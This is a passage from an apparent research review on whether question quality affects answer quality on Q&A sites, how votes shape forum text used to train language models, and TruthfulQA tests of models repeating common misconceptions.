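Without a tag, the words alone may not show whether a question is a joke. Ziser and colleagues point out that asking whether a product can also make coffee is sensible if the product is a teapot and a joke if it is a Swiss army knife. Automatic methods have struggled to detect humor when they couldn't use the topic as a clue. Ziser and colleagues cite an attempt to predict which lines in recorded talks made the audience laugh. It compared funny and unfunny lines from the same talks and was right only 53% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' classifier for Reddit comments also did relatively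 badly on humor, and it generally did worst on the labels that people had trouble agreeing on. Current language models are much stronger than these systems and would probably do better, though they still couldn't recover an intention that left no trace in the text.

A deadpan joke can read exactly like an honest mistake. A reader might tell the two apart from the name of the forum, the writer's other posts or the laughter in the replies, but a copy of the answer may include none of these, and a model that later repeats it could present the joke as fact.

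## Records, field experiments and surveys on question quality and effort

Researchers have looked for a link between question quality and answerer effort in voting records, in experiments where they posted the questions themselves, and in a survey of people who had read a question without answering it.

### Question and answer scores on Stack Overflow

The largest set of records comes from Stack Overflow. In *Want a Good Answer?*, Yao, Akoglu and colleagues (2013) analyzed 1,815,140 questions posted between July 2008 and August 2011, along with the answers that arrived within 24 hours. They used a post's score as the measure of its quality. A question's score had a correlation of 0.45 with the average score of its answers and 0.74 with the score of its highest-scoring answer, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation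 that the relationship accounts for, which is about 20% for the average answer score and 55% for the highest.

The 0.74 may be high partly because popular questions probably attract more answers, and the highest of ten scores is usually higher than the highest of two, even if all the answers are equally good.

The correlation also depends heavily on which posts are included. About 40% of the questions had a score of 0 and another 25% had a score of 1. Yao and colleagues wanted to train a program to predict scores, and on these data it could look accurate by predicting a low score for everything. So they randomly deleted two-thirds of the questions scoring 0 and half of those scoring 1, then thinned the answers in the same way. In the remaining data, the correlation between a question's score and the average score of its answers was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation.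 They don't explain the drop, and they still describe the link between question and answer quality as strong.

They also grouped the questions by score and worked out how the answers in each group scored. The table below sums some of their columns.

| Score of the question | Answers below 0 | Answers at 0 or 1 | Answers at 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 4.58% | 46.66% | 5.75% |
| 0 | 1.97% | 55.83% | 2.54% |
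| 1 | 1.96% | 42.82% | 5.05% |
| 5 | 2.34% | 24.53% | 22.20% |
| 11 to 50 | 2.51% | 17.42% | 40.01% |
| Above 100 | 2.43% | 8.60% | 63.11% |

An answer to a question scoring above 100 was about 25 times as likely to score 6 or more as an answer to a question scoring 0. The percentages appear to describe the data after some answers scoring 0 or 1 were deleted, so they understate how many answers received those scores. Counting each remaining answer at 0 three times and each one at 1 twice roughly corrects for the deletions and hardly changes the pattern. The share of answers scoring 6 or more becomes 3.4% for questions below 0, 1.4% for questions at 0 and 56% for questions above 100.

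In the table, questions with scores below 0 had more high-scoring answers than questions at 0, and their answers were also more than twice as likely to have negative scores. These two details don't fit the idea that good questions simply get good answers. To explain the high scores, Yao and colleagues suggest that some answerers won support by pointing out what was wrong with the question. Attention could also explain them. At least one person read a question with a negative score closely enough to vote it down, while a question at 0 may have had almost no readers. The attention explanation better fits the larger share of answers with negative scores.

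Voters also rejected about 2% of the answers both to questions at 0 and to very popular questions. If poor questions attracted poor answers, the share should have been higher for questions at 0. With the deleted answers put back, the shares are 1.1% for questions at 0 and 2.2% for questions above 100. The popular questions therefore had more answers with high scores and also slightly more with negative ones, as they would if they had more readers.

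### Pages with many readers

A question and its answers appear on the same page, so anything that brings more readers to the page brings more votes to both. Suppose 100 people read one page and 10,000 read another, and on each page 1% of readers upvote the question and 2% upvote the answer. The question and answer score 1 and 2 on the first page, and 100 and 200 on the second. Question and answer scores are perfectly correlated across the two pages, even though readers liked both questions equally and both answers equally.

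Real differences in readership can be much larger than this. Sha, Shi and Haller (2020), in *How question quality drives Web performance in Community Question Answering sites*, collected 63,974 randomly chosen questions from Zhihu, a large Chinese site similar to Quora. The pages averaged 4,371 views and ranged from one view to almost five million. The team then ranked features of the questions by how closely they followed page views from month to month. The numbers of followers, comments and answers and the asker's standing on the site followed views more closely than the question's length and other features of its text did. Followers and comments partly result from traffic, so the ranking can't establish what brought readers to a page, but it gives little reason to think that careful writing was the main cause.

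The correlations from Stack Overflow aren't adjusted for page views, so answers on busy pages may have high scores only because more people saw them. In that case, their text is no better than the text on quiet pages, and a model trained on the site would have no difference to imitate. But if the answers on busy pages are more thorough, a model could learn to associate the kinds of questions on those pages with thorough answers, whatever the cause. We can't tell from the scores which is true, and scores are also a poor measure of whether an answer is correct.

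### Expert ratings instead of votes

Researchers at the University of Minnesota avoided the problem by ignoring votes. They took 100 questions each from Yahoo! Answers, Ask MetaFilter and Answerbag, a site where people could post anonymously. Two specialists in rhetoric read about 2,600 answers without being told which site they came from. They rated each set of answers from 1 to 5 on how well it met the asker's needs and on how much lasting knowledge it contained. Their ratings agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.74 on the first measure and 0.70 on the second.

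The researchers then tried to predict these ratings from the questions. Their model accounted for 59% of the variation in lasting knowledge (R² = 0.59). The site, the type of question and how long the question would stay relevant all improved the prediction. Answers to requests for an existing solution, such as how to unlock a hidden song in a video game, averaged 3.50, and answers to questions about people's favorites averaged 1.11. This difference reflects subject matter more than effort, since even a painstaking answer about someone's favorite song is unlikely to be useful to many people ten years later.

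The model accounted for only 28% of the variation in how well the asker's needs were met, and the site was the only reliable predictor. Ask MetaFilter averaged 4.29, compared with 3.02 for Answerbag and 2.98 for Yahoo! Answers. The predictors included the question's length and a panel's judgment of whether the asker could get more or better answers by revising it. That judgment, which is close to a direct rating of question quality, did not reliably predict either outcome.

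This is evidence against a large effect of question quality within a site, although 300 questions are too few to rule out a modest one. Ask MetaFilter charged $5 to join, and its members expected questions to pose a real problem, so its questions may have been more careful on average. If so, the statistical model's estimate of the site's effect could include some of the effect of better questions. A language model could learn the same difference from the site's name or style, without using how well any one question was written.

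### Paying for an answer

In records like these, researchers don't control who asks what. Field experiments solve part of this problem because the researchers write or choose the questions, change one condition and have raters judge the replies. The best-documented experiments changed the reward, so they test whether people adjust their effort to what is offered, but not how people respond to a careless question.

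For their experiment at Google Answers, Chen and colleagues used questions that the public had sent to the Internet Public Library, a free service staffed by volunteers and library students. They picked questions that had taken the volunteers about an hour to answer, and dropped any that their own assistants could answer within ten minutes or couldn't answer within thirty. This left 100 questions, including one about why residents of Vermont don't have to include return postage when they enter contests.

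The team posted 100 questions in four groups of 25. It offered a fixed price of $20 for the first group, a fixed price of $30 for the second, $20 plus a promised $10 tip for any answer for the third, and $20 plus a promised $10 tip for a good answer for the fourth. The team posted each question under a different user name so that no asker could build a reputation. Google's paid answerers replied to 76 of the questions, and the team analyzed 75 of the answers. Eight graduate students with training in library reference work rated each answer without seeing its price or its author.

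The team could not watch the answerers work, so it used word count to measure effort. To check this measure, the assistants asked 14 of the answerers how long they had spent. Reported time and answer length had a correlation of 0.64. Length is therefore a reasonable but rough guide to effort, though the check relies on self-reports from a few people.

Chen and colleagues concluded that higher prices led to longer answers but not better ones. The evidence on length comes mainly from 125 older questions in the site's archive, where each extra dollar went with 13 more words. Among the 75 experimental questions, each extra dollar went with about 7 more words, but the standard error was 23 words, so the true effect could easily have been zero or negative.

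Askers in the Google Answers archive set their own prices, and they may have offered more when a question needed a longer answer. Hsieh, Kraut and Hudson (2010), in *Why Pay?*, found a similar pattern at Mahalo Answers, where any member could answer and earn the reward. Among 400 questions with a reward from the asker, difficulty was the only trait that reliably predicted how much the asker offered. The evidence that money made people at Google Answers work harder is therefore weaker than the summary of the experiment suggests.

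The price had no detectable effect on quality in the experiment, the archive or the two combined. Promising a tip, which people later tried with chatbots, had no clear effect on length or quality in the experiment. Making the tip depend on a good answer also had no detectable effect on quality.

The answerer's reputation was a better predictor. Google Answers showed each answerer's average rating from past customers, from one to five stars. In the experiment, an answerer whose rating was a tenth of a star higher wrote about 137 more words, and the raters judged higher-rated people's answers to be better. The team could not assign answerers to questions at random, so highly rated people may have chosen questions they could answer well.

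A similar difference appeared on Yahoo! Answers, a free site. For *Measuring the Effectiveness of Answers in Yahoo! Answers*, Chua and Banerjee had three coders post about 600 questions there in 2011 and 2012 and rate the replies without seeing the answerers' reputations. Members with more points generally gave better and more detailed answers, while those with fewer points wrote more readable ones. These results suggest much of the variation in answer quality comes from who decides to reply.

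### Why two experiments on pay disagree

*Predictors of answer quality in online Q&A sites* found, by contrast, that paying more led to better answers. According to *Study finds you get what you pay for* (2008), a University of Minnesota news release, the researchers posted 126 questions across several sites. A panel gave the highest ratings to Google Answers responses that cost $10 or more, which were long and detailed, with many links to sources. Answers that cost $3 were about as good as the free ones on Yahoo! Answers. Those free answers were better than the ones from reference librarians and from a site that put questions to individual experts.

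Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. Their own raters had professional training, while the Minnesota raters were undergraduates studying English, who may have given high ratings to answers that looked like a lot of work. *Does Anyone Know How to Get Good Answers?* (Teevan, Morris and Panovich, 2016) provides some support for this, reporting that answer length and number of links were the properties most closely related to judged quality in the Minnesota experiment. If higher pay leads to longer answers and raters favor length, pay will seem to improve quality. But longer answers with more sources are often better, so this doesn't prove the undergraduates were wrong.

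The other reason is that the raters judged different things. Chen and colleagues' raters judged only the official answer, because only its author was paid. The Minnesota raters judged the official answer together with the free comments that other users had added. A high price might attract more people to the question and improve the whole page without improving the official answer.

Hsieh and colleagues' results from Mahalo Answers fit this explanation. Questions with rewards above $3 received 1.25 times as many answers as $1 questions, and 1.33 times as many answers from members with above-average ratings. But the reward had no reliable effect on whether the asker gave the chosen answer a good rating. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are a weak measure, because some askers never gave one and others may have been generous to people whose help they wanted again.

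The prices may also matter. The Minnesota experiment found a difference between answers at $3 and those at $10 or more, while Chen and colleagues compared $20 with $30. If $10 was enough to get a proper attempt, both experiments could be right. The archive data count somewhat against this, since they cover prices from $2 to $200 and also show no link between price and quality. But askers chose those prices to suit their questions.

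A higher price may also have made people more likely to answer. Chen and colleagues analyzed answers to 23 of the 25 questions posted at $30 and 17 of the 25 posted at a fixed $20. A difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so it is only suggestive, and counting the one answer they left out could narrow the gap slightly. The promised tips seem to have had little effect, with 18 answers when the tip was unconditional and 17 when it depended on quality.

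### How the asker comes across

Askers who show effort might get more effort in return. Wu and Korfiatis (2013) propose in *You Scratch Someone's Back and We'll Scratch Yours* that members of question-answering sites constantly adjust their kindness to the effort they see others making. If they are right, people would hold back on a careless question even when they could easily answer it.

Some questions in the Minnesota experiment were written to give people a reason to help. In one, the asker wanted to know which actress spoke the first female line in a talking film, and mentioned having already found the first male line on Wikipedia. In another, the asker wanted the best way to make spare ribs and promised to cook the recipe if it was worth the trouble.

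Hsieh and colleagues paid online workers to rate 800 questions from Mahalo Answers, using only the text of each question. The workers judged, among other things, how sincerely the asker seemed to want an answer and how polite the question was. Among questions for which the asker offered a reward, those that seemed more sincere received longer answers, even after the team controlled for the size of the reward, the difficulty of the question and several other traits. Politeness made no significant difference.

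This is the most direct evidence here that people respond to signs of effort or sincerity in a question, but it is weak. Across all 800 questions, the correlation between sincerity and average answer length was only 0.11. Raters agreed less about politeness than about sincerity, which makes an effect of politeness harder to detect, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.59. Sincerity was also not randomly assigned, so questions that seemed sincere may have needed longer answers for other reasons.

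Teevan and colleagues assigned wording at random, though on Facebook instead of a question-answering site. They had 282 Microsoft employees post one of twelve versions of the question "Should I watch E.T.?" to their friends. The versions varied in whether they ended in a question mark or began with "I wonder", whether they opened with the sentence "Taking it easy.", and whether they addressed "anyone", the person's "movie buff friends" or nobody in particular. Overall, 82% of the posts received a response and 59% received a direct recommendation. Teevan and colleagues conclude that phrasing affects the number, quality and speed of replies.

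The experiment shows that small changes in wording can change what people write back. It is weaker evidence about carelessness, because all twelve versions were short, clear and correctly spelled. The people replying were also the asker's friends, who might answer a sloppy question that a stranger would ignore. In an earlier survey by the same team, people reported slightly more useful responses to questions with fewer sentences (a correlation of -0.13). So extra detail does not always help, at least among friends and for simple questions.

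### Why members skip questions

People can also ignore a poor question. Dearman and Truong (2010), in *Why Users of Yahoo! Answers Do Not Answer Questions*, surveyed active members about questions they had read but not answered. They contacted 731 people, and 135 completed the survey. Of these, 100 had appeared on the site's public lists of top contributors, and the other 35 had answered some of the same questions. Dearman and Truong asked each respondent for five reasons they might not answer a question. Two researchers sorted the 595 reasons into seven groups.

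| Reason for not answering | Number of reasons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nature or content of the question | 230 | 39% |
| Time, effort or expertise required of the answerer | 107 | 18% |
| Other people have already answered | 92 | 15% |
| Wording of the question | 90 | 15% |
| How the asker might take the answer | 30 | 5% |
| Too little time or effort by the asker | 29 | 5% |
| The asker's character or past behavior | 17 | 3% |

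The 90 complaints about wording were not all about carelessness. Some were about questions that made no sense, left out necessary information or used text-message spelling, but others were about questions that were too long and detailed. The 29 complaints about the asker's own effort were often about questions that a quick search would have answered. One member found it difficult to take people seriously if they were "too lazy" to do their own research. Complaints about wording and effort together make up a fifth of the reasons.

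Carelessness may matter somewhat more than that. Some of the 230 complaints about content concerned insincere questions, including ones members thought an asker had posted to stir up trouble. Some of the 107 complaints about time and effort were about questions that took too much work to answer properly, and a vague question can create extra work. But others in that group came from people who didn't know the answer, and Dearman and Truong don't give separate counts.

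Dearman and Truong caution that the counts show which reasons people mentioned, not how often each one stops somebody from answering. Each person had five slots to fill, so a minor annoyance could count as much as a major one. The respondents were also unusually committed, answering an average of 87 questions a week. They explained why they skipped questions, not why they answered hastily, so their replies don't show whether they would have answered a badly written question carefully or carelessly.

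The survey shows that these members also answered questions whose answers they didn't already know. On a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always), they rated how often they answered at 5.8 on average when they knew the answer, and at 4.7 when they didn't know it but could find or otherwise provide one. So they were often willing to do extra work, and many of their complaints are about askers who seemed not to deserve it or who made the work harder than necessary.

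### Unanswered questions in the archive

The share of questions that go unanswered varies widely by site. Dearman and Truong cite a range from 5% to 53% across different kinds of service. On Stack Overflow, 7.7% of the questions that Yao and colleagues started with had no answer, and they dropped these before calculating any correlations. Of the roughly 600 questions that Chua and Banerjee had posted on Yahoo! Answers, 464 received a reply within four days, so nearly a quarter got none in that time. Those questions came from other sites, and the team had checked them well enough to sort them by type, so even understandable questions can go unanswered.

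Trained volunteers also leave questions unanswered. According to Chen and colleagues, the Internet Public Library left between a third and a half of the questions it received unanswered. Some asked for legal or medical advice, which was outside its scope, and others clearly came from quizzes or exams. In other cases, the volunteers ran out of time.

An unanswered question may still appear in a model's training data, but it gives the model no answer to imitate, not even a bad one. Suppose a site receives 100 careful and 100 careless questions. Members answer 90 of the careful ones, and 70% of those get a good answer. They answer 50 of the careless ones, and 60% of those get a good answer. A careful asker then has a 63% chance of a good answer and a careless asker has a 30% chance, so carelessness lowers the chance by 33 percentage points. But a model can learn only from the answers that were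 written, and among the answered questions the difference is only 10 points.

The same filter affects the voting records. Careless questions that get answers are probably not typical, because they may be easy or interesting enough to attract a reply despite their spelling mistakes. Leaving out the unanswered questions would then make carelessness look less harmful to askers than it is. Shared page views have the opposite effect, making the link between question and answer quality look stronger. We can't tell from the scores alone which effect is larger.

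Answers in the archive can also get worse when the people who skip a question are mostly the ones who would have answered it well. On the invented site, experts are right 90% of the time, guessers 40% and jokers never. If five experts, four guessers and one joker all answer a careful question, 61% of their answers are right on average. If the same ten people read a careless question and four of the experts skip it, 42% of the remaining six answers are right on average. No one who answered the careless question tried less hard, but a model trained on both pages would still be trained on worse answers to the careless question.

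It isn't clear that skilled people are more selective in this way. In the survey, top and regular contributors gave almost the same reasons for skipping questions. Complaints about wording made up 15.0% of top contributors' reasons and 15.4% of regular contributors', and complaints about lazy askers made up 5.0% and 4.4%. But points reward activity as well as skill. The survey also covered few casual members, so it can't show whether bad spelling puts off people who drop in to post a joke.

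Rafaeli, Raban and Ravid, cited by Chen and colleagues, counted 77,675 questions at Google Answers and found that 49% had an official answer, 28% had only comments from other users, and 23% had neither. Google's answerers sometimes asked for clarification before posting an answer. A model trained on such exchanges can learn to ask what a person means when a question is unclear, which is much more useful than giving a worse answer.

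## How question-answering text enters training data

When developers copy a question-answering site's pages for training data, they usually discard much of the text and often separate an answer from its score, its author or even its question. These choices limit which human habits a model can learn. Companies publish little about the data used to train commercial models, so the best evidence about these choices comes from groups that release their training data along with their models.

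### Votes in early training data

OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose web pages for training GPT-2, an early language model. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team saved the text of pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least 3. The team took the votes as a sign that people had found a link interesting, educational or just funny. The dataset, WebText, had about eight million documents. Reddit users helped select this text but didn't write most of it.

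In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2020) included answers directly, with Stack Exchange making up about 5% of their training mix. For each question, they kept up to three answers with at least three up-votes each and left out the scores and all other information about the posts.

*Dolma* (2024) is a dataset of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that the Allen Institute for AI built for its OLMo models. About 80 billion of those tokens, just under 3%, came from Reddit. The team dropped comments with a score below 3, comments shorter than 500 characters, and posts that an author had deleted or a moderator had removed. The length rule probably removed more jokes than the score rule, since most joking replies are short and a popular joke easily reaches a score of 3. The team also removed duplicates, partly to reduce "copypasta", text that people paste repeatedly for comic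 effect.

The Dolma team trained small models on Reddit threads formatted in three ways, as separate posts, as comments joined into a dialogue, and as whole threads. Separate posts gave the best benchmark results, so the team used that format, and Reddit answers in Dolma appear without their questions. A model can still learn a false claim or a joking style from these answers, but it can't learn which questions people answered carelessly.

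### A quality filter built partly on one forum's votes

Most training text now comes from general copies of the web, which include question-answering pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) started with 200 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They extracted the readable text, used simple rules to remove spam and other junk, and removed duplicates. They then used a classifier to score the remaining documents for quality and kept the top 10%. This left 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original 240 trillion.

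The team trained the classifier on about 200,000 examples of good text and as many random web documents. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of AI-written instructions and responses, and from high-scoring posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), where people ask for simple explanations. *ELI5* (2019), the paper that first turned the forum into a dataset, used the highest-scoring answer to each question as the reference. For 63% of the questions, at least one other answer also met the paper's vote requirement.

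The classifier uses words and pairs of neighboring words, and gives a page a high score if its wording resembles the good examples. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that those examples are mostly instructions and answers to questions, unlike the encyclopedia articles and books in more conventional reference sets. Votes on one forum therefore helped define what counted as quality across the whole web. But the classifier doesn't check facts, so a fluent explanation of a myth could score higher than a terse correct answer.

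Li and colleagues tested the choice of examples by training a model on the pages each version of the classifier selected. In the table, the general score is an average over 22 tests, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and guessing scores about 25% on it.

| Examples of good text | General score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
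| OpenHermes and ELI5 | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0% |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 | 24.4% |

OpenWebText2 is a later imitation of WebText, so it also depends on Reddit votes, yet it had the lowest general score. Votes alone therefore can't explain why the first set of examples worked best. The question-and-answer format probably mattered more, because many of the tests consist of questions. The comparison also combines OpenHermes with ELI5, so we can't tell how much ELI5 contributed.

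The team also tried adding text from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and GitHub, which together made up a third of the mix. This helped models trained on three weaker web datasets, but with the new filtered dataset it lowered the general score from 31.1 to 29.9. Because the team added all five sources at once, the result doesn't show the effect of Stack Exchange alone, but it does give developers less reason to add such archives during the main stage of pretraining.

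### Recent open models

The Allen Institute used the DataComp-LM dataset for its next generation of models. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the dataset made up 95% of the 3.9 trillion tokens in the main pretraining mix. The institute added Stack Exchange text during midtraining, a shorter final stage of pretraining on more carefully selected material. It took a September 2024 archive of 186 forums and kept only questions that had a score of at least 3 and an accepted answer with a score of at least 5. This left about 2.5 million documents, or 1.26 billion tokens.

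According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), Stack Exchange made up between 1.7% and 2.5% of the midtraining mixes. For the 7-billion-parameter model, that is about 0.03% of all training tokens in a single run. The web pages in the training data also contained an unknown amount of question-answering text, so the total was higher.

These thresholds wouldn't remove many insecure programming answers, because neither scores nor acceptance separated them from secure ones in the Stack Overflow audits. The question threshold may matter more for quality matching. Careless questions probably score low, so the rule removes many of them along with their answers, and a model has little chance to learn from this source how people respond to such questions.

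*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) went further and had no separate Reddit or Stack Exchange source in its main pretraining mix, 76% of which was web pages. ELI5 still influenced which pages were selected, because the team trained a new quality classifier on ELI5, OpenHermes and two collections of chatbot conversations. The team used the classifier's scores to decide whether to keep a page and how often to repeat it. In one example, they discarded the bottom 40% of pages and used the top 5% seven times.

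The team also sorted pages by topic with WebOrganizer, a tool introduced in *Organize the Web* (2025). It can sort pages by format too, and one of the formats is question-and-answer forums. Its developers labeled a collection of 200 billion tokens and found that they could adjust the shares of topics and formats and combine this with quality filtering. Someone building a training set could therefore use more or less forum text without changing the balance of topics.

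Ettinger and colleagues sorted text only by topic, so they did not directly set a share for forums. But they used small test models to choose the topic shares, and this greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software. This probably favored programming questions over relationship questions. If conversational questions get more joking answers, as seems likely, it would also have reduced their share.

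Reddit returned in midtraining as multiple-choice questions, which made up 5.9% of the mix. The team used GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to write them from posts and comments in academic forums. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes what appears to be the same method in detail. Researchers paired each post with its highest-scoring direct reply and used questions from MMLU to find 151 relevant forums. GPT-4o mini then rewrote the pairs in seven question formats, with instructions to include only academic questions.

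In a test with an earlier OLMo model, using the rewritten posts instead of the originals raised the MMLU score from 62% to 66%. The team had modeled the question formats on MMLU, so part of the gain may come from practice with that kind of exam. Rewriting also removes spelling mistakes, informal language and most signs of a joke. None of the steps checks facts, so a false claim could end up as the "correct" option in a neatly written exam question.

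### Licensing agreements

Commercial developers can pay for data that these open datasets don't contain. Reddit announced agreements with Google in February 2024 and OpenAI in May 2024 that gave them access to its data interface, which supplies posts directly. In the filing for its stock-market listing that year, Reddit valued the data licenses it had signed in January at $203 million, over terms of two to three years. Stack Overflow also announced agreements with Google and OpenAI in the first half of 2024.

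A direct feed can preserve scores and thread structure, which are often missing from scraped text. It is unclear from the announcements how much of the material the companies use for pretraining and whether they keep the scores. Some of the material is for retrieval, in which a program fetches posts when a model needs them to answer a question, so not all of the data the companies pay for necessarily becomes training text.

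### What remains of a thread

The four documented sources differ in how much of the original exchange they preserve.

| Source | Vote rule | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange in The Pile | Up to three answers, each with at least 3 up-votes | Question and answers |
| Reddit in Dolma | Comment score of at least 3 | Each comment separately |
| Stack Exchange in OLMo 2 | Question score of at least 3, answer score of at least 5 | Question and answer |
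| Reddit in Olmo 3 | Highest-scoring reply (in the FlexOlmo version) | New multiple-choice questions |

In all four cases, the developers used scores to select text but left the scores out of the training data. This selection also removed most low-scoring answers. A model trained on these sources gets many approved answers, few rejected ones for comparison, and no sign that readers judged them.

A copy of an ordinary Stack Overflow web page may include several answers, with vote counts and user names if the extraction program keeps them. Sites often show popular answers first, so the order of the answers can also indicate approval. A copy may also contain a post that its author later deleted. The page's address is less likely to reach the model. Li and colleagues, for example, stored addresses separately from the text.

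Removing jokes would narrow the accuracy gap between answers to careful and careless questions, but not close it. Suppose a filter deletes every joke from the invented site and nothing else. The remaining answers are right 72% of the time for careful questions and 53% for careless ones. A gap of 19 percentage points remains, down from 26, because guessers still write most of the remaining answers to careless questions.

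### Labels for source and quality

Developers could also keep weaker text and label it, so that a model can learn to tell it from better text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers placed each page's web address before its text. They left the addresses out at the end of pretraining so that the model would also work without them. The method sped up pretraining by up to 33%. They could then steer the finished model by putting an address before the prompt. Wikipedia's address reduced harmful output, and the address of an invented quiz site improved results on general-knowledge questions.

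In the quiz-site experiment, the model had the same knowledge with and without the address, so it could give better answers than it ordinarily did. The address probably made the model more likely to answer as a knowledgeable writer would. The researchers did not repeat the training runs, although they estimated that chance differences were small. They also did not test whether the effect lasts through post-training.

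Labels can also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) studied models trained on artificial text whose hidden structure the researchers controlled. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring that structure from a short, unlabeled prompt, but they caught up when the prompt was longer. A model that can rely on a label has less need to learn the clues in the text itself. If the same is true of ordinary language, a model trained with labels might react less to a short, careless question, but it might also miss signs that an expert is writing.

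A site's address doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones on the same site. On the invented site, a model given only the site's name would still do much worse on careless questions. If every training answer had a label for its author's type, prompting with the "expert" label would raise accuracy to 90% on both kinds of question.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested labels on individual pieces of text. Automatic scorers marked each piece as good or bad according to whether it was offensive, revealed personal information or broke rules of programming style. Prompting the model with the "good" label reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten. None of the scorers measured whether a statement was true, and truth is much harder to label reliably. Forum scores are easy to use as labels, but a model trained to produce high-scoring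 answers would also learn to produce popular jokes and insecure code.

### Votes and selected answers in post-training

Developers can bring back low-scoring answers in post-training to compare them with better ones. A preference model takes a question and an answer and produces a number. It learns to give the better of two answers a higher number. Developers can then use these numbers to train an assistant.

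Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, first trained preference models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on smaller sets of human judgments. They ranked Stack Exchange answers with this formula:

value = log₂(1 + score), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative score gets a value of −1. The logarithm reduces the effect of very large scores, so a score of 7 gives a value of 3 and a score of 63 gives only 6. Acceptance can also reverse a ranking. An accepted answer with a score of 7 (value 4) ranks above an unaccepted answer with a score of 10. The preference model therefore learns a mixture of what voters and askers approved of.

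Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta released the Stanford Human Preferences dataset in connection with their 2022 work on dataset difficulty. It contains 385,000 comparisons from 18 Reddit forums, including r/askscience and r/legaladvice. Early comments have more time to attract votes, so a comment counts as preferred only if it was posted later than the other comment and has a higher score. This makes the comparison fairer, but the preferred answer can still be wrong.

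Developers can also train an assistant directly on selected answers. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used only 1,000 examples to find out how few are enough. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for creative writing and 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" selected high-scoring Stack Exchange questions that made sense from the title alone and used the top answer if its score was at least 10. It excluded answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used the first person, or mentioned other answers. It also removed links and images. These rules remove many signs that an answer came from a forum, including personal stories and arguments with other members.

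The team trained one version of a smaller model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT rated responses from the version trained on filtered answers about half a point more helpful on a six-point scale. Because the filters selected for length and style as well as votes, the improvement doesn't show that higher-scoring answers are more accurate.

Zhou and colleagues were more cautious about Reddit. They write that highly upvoted answers there "tend to be humorous or trolling" and that witty, sarcastic comments often get more votes than informative ones. They took only questions from r/AskReddit and used them in their test set. But they give no count to support their claim about upvoted answers, which seems too broad for Reddit as a whole. Other teams found top-scoring answers from ELI5 and the academic forums useful, though they also filtered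 or rewrote the text.

At most about 6% of direct replies in Reddit's question threads were labeled as humor. That figure covers all direct replies, not just the most popular ones, so it doesn't show how often a joke gets the most votes. At 6%, a thread with 20 replies would have about one joke, which could still often rank first if voters strongly favored jokes.

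## Tests of whether pretrained models repeat common errors and jokes

Training data shows which habits a model could have learned, but researchers have to question the model to find out which ones it did learn. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) made the first direct test of imitative falsehoods in *TruthfulQA*. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception, superstition or conspiracy theory, and put them to the language models of the time.

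### The 2021 results

The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and fiction. Two examples are what happens if you smash a mirror and where fortune cookies originated. The team tried its first batch several times on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and threw out any question that the model consistently got right, which left 437. The team then used what it had learned to write 380 more, without trying them on the model first.

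An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false. "I have no comment" therefore counted, so the team also judged whether each answer was informative. The graders did not know which model had written an answer. For comparison, one person answered 250 of the questions, with internet access and a suggested limit of two minutes per question.

| Who or what answered | True | True and informative |
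|---|---|---|
| One person | 94% | 87% |
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, "helpful" prompt | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, "harmful" prompt | 12.5% | 10.9% |

Models with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, are usually better at predicting text. But the larger versions of GPT-3 were less truthful on this test, and GPT-2 and a family of open models called GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend. Lin and colleagues had expected this, because a model that predicts human text better should also predict human misconceptions better. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only that you smash a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

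The last column is less dramatic. The smallest GPT-3 gave true but uninformative answers to 23% of the questions, and the largest did so for only 2%. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly, from 14% to 18%. So the larger models gave substantive answers to more of the questions, and most of those answers were false, but they had not lost correct answers that the smaller ones gave.

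The "helpful" prompt described a Professor Smith who avoided common myths and declined to comment unless completely certain. It raised the share of true answers to 58%, the best score, but this score also calls for caution because 37% of all answers were true but uninformative.

### Did the false answers come from the training text?

These scores can't be used as an error rate for ordinary questions, because the team chose the questions to cause errors and selected more than half of them by trying them on the largest GPT-3. On a scale from 0 to 1, that model had an average truth score of 0.28 on the questions that the team had not tried on it, while the published averages imply a score of about 0.14 on the others. On the untried questions, it also did slightly better than the 6.7-billion-parameter version, which scored 0.26, but worse than the two smallest versions.

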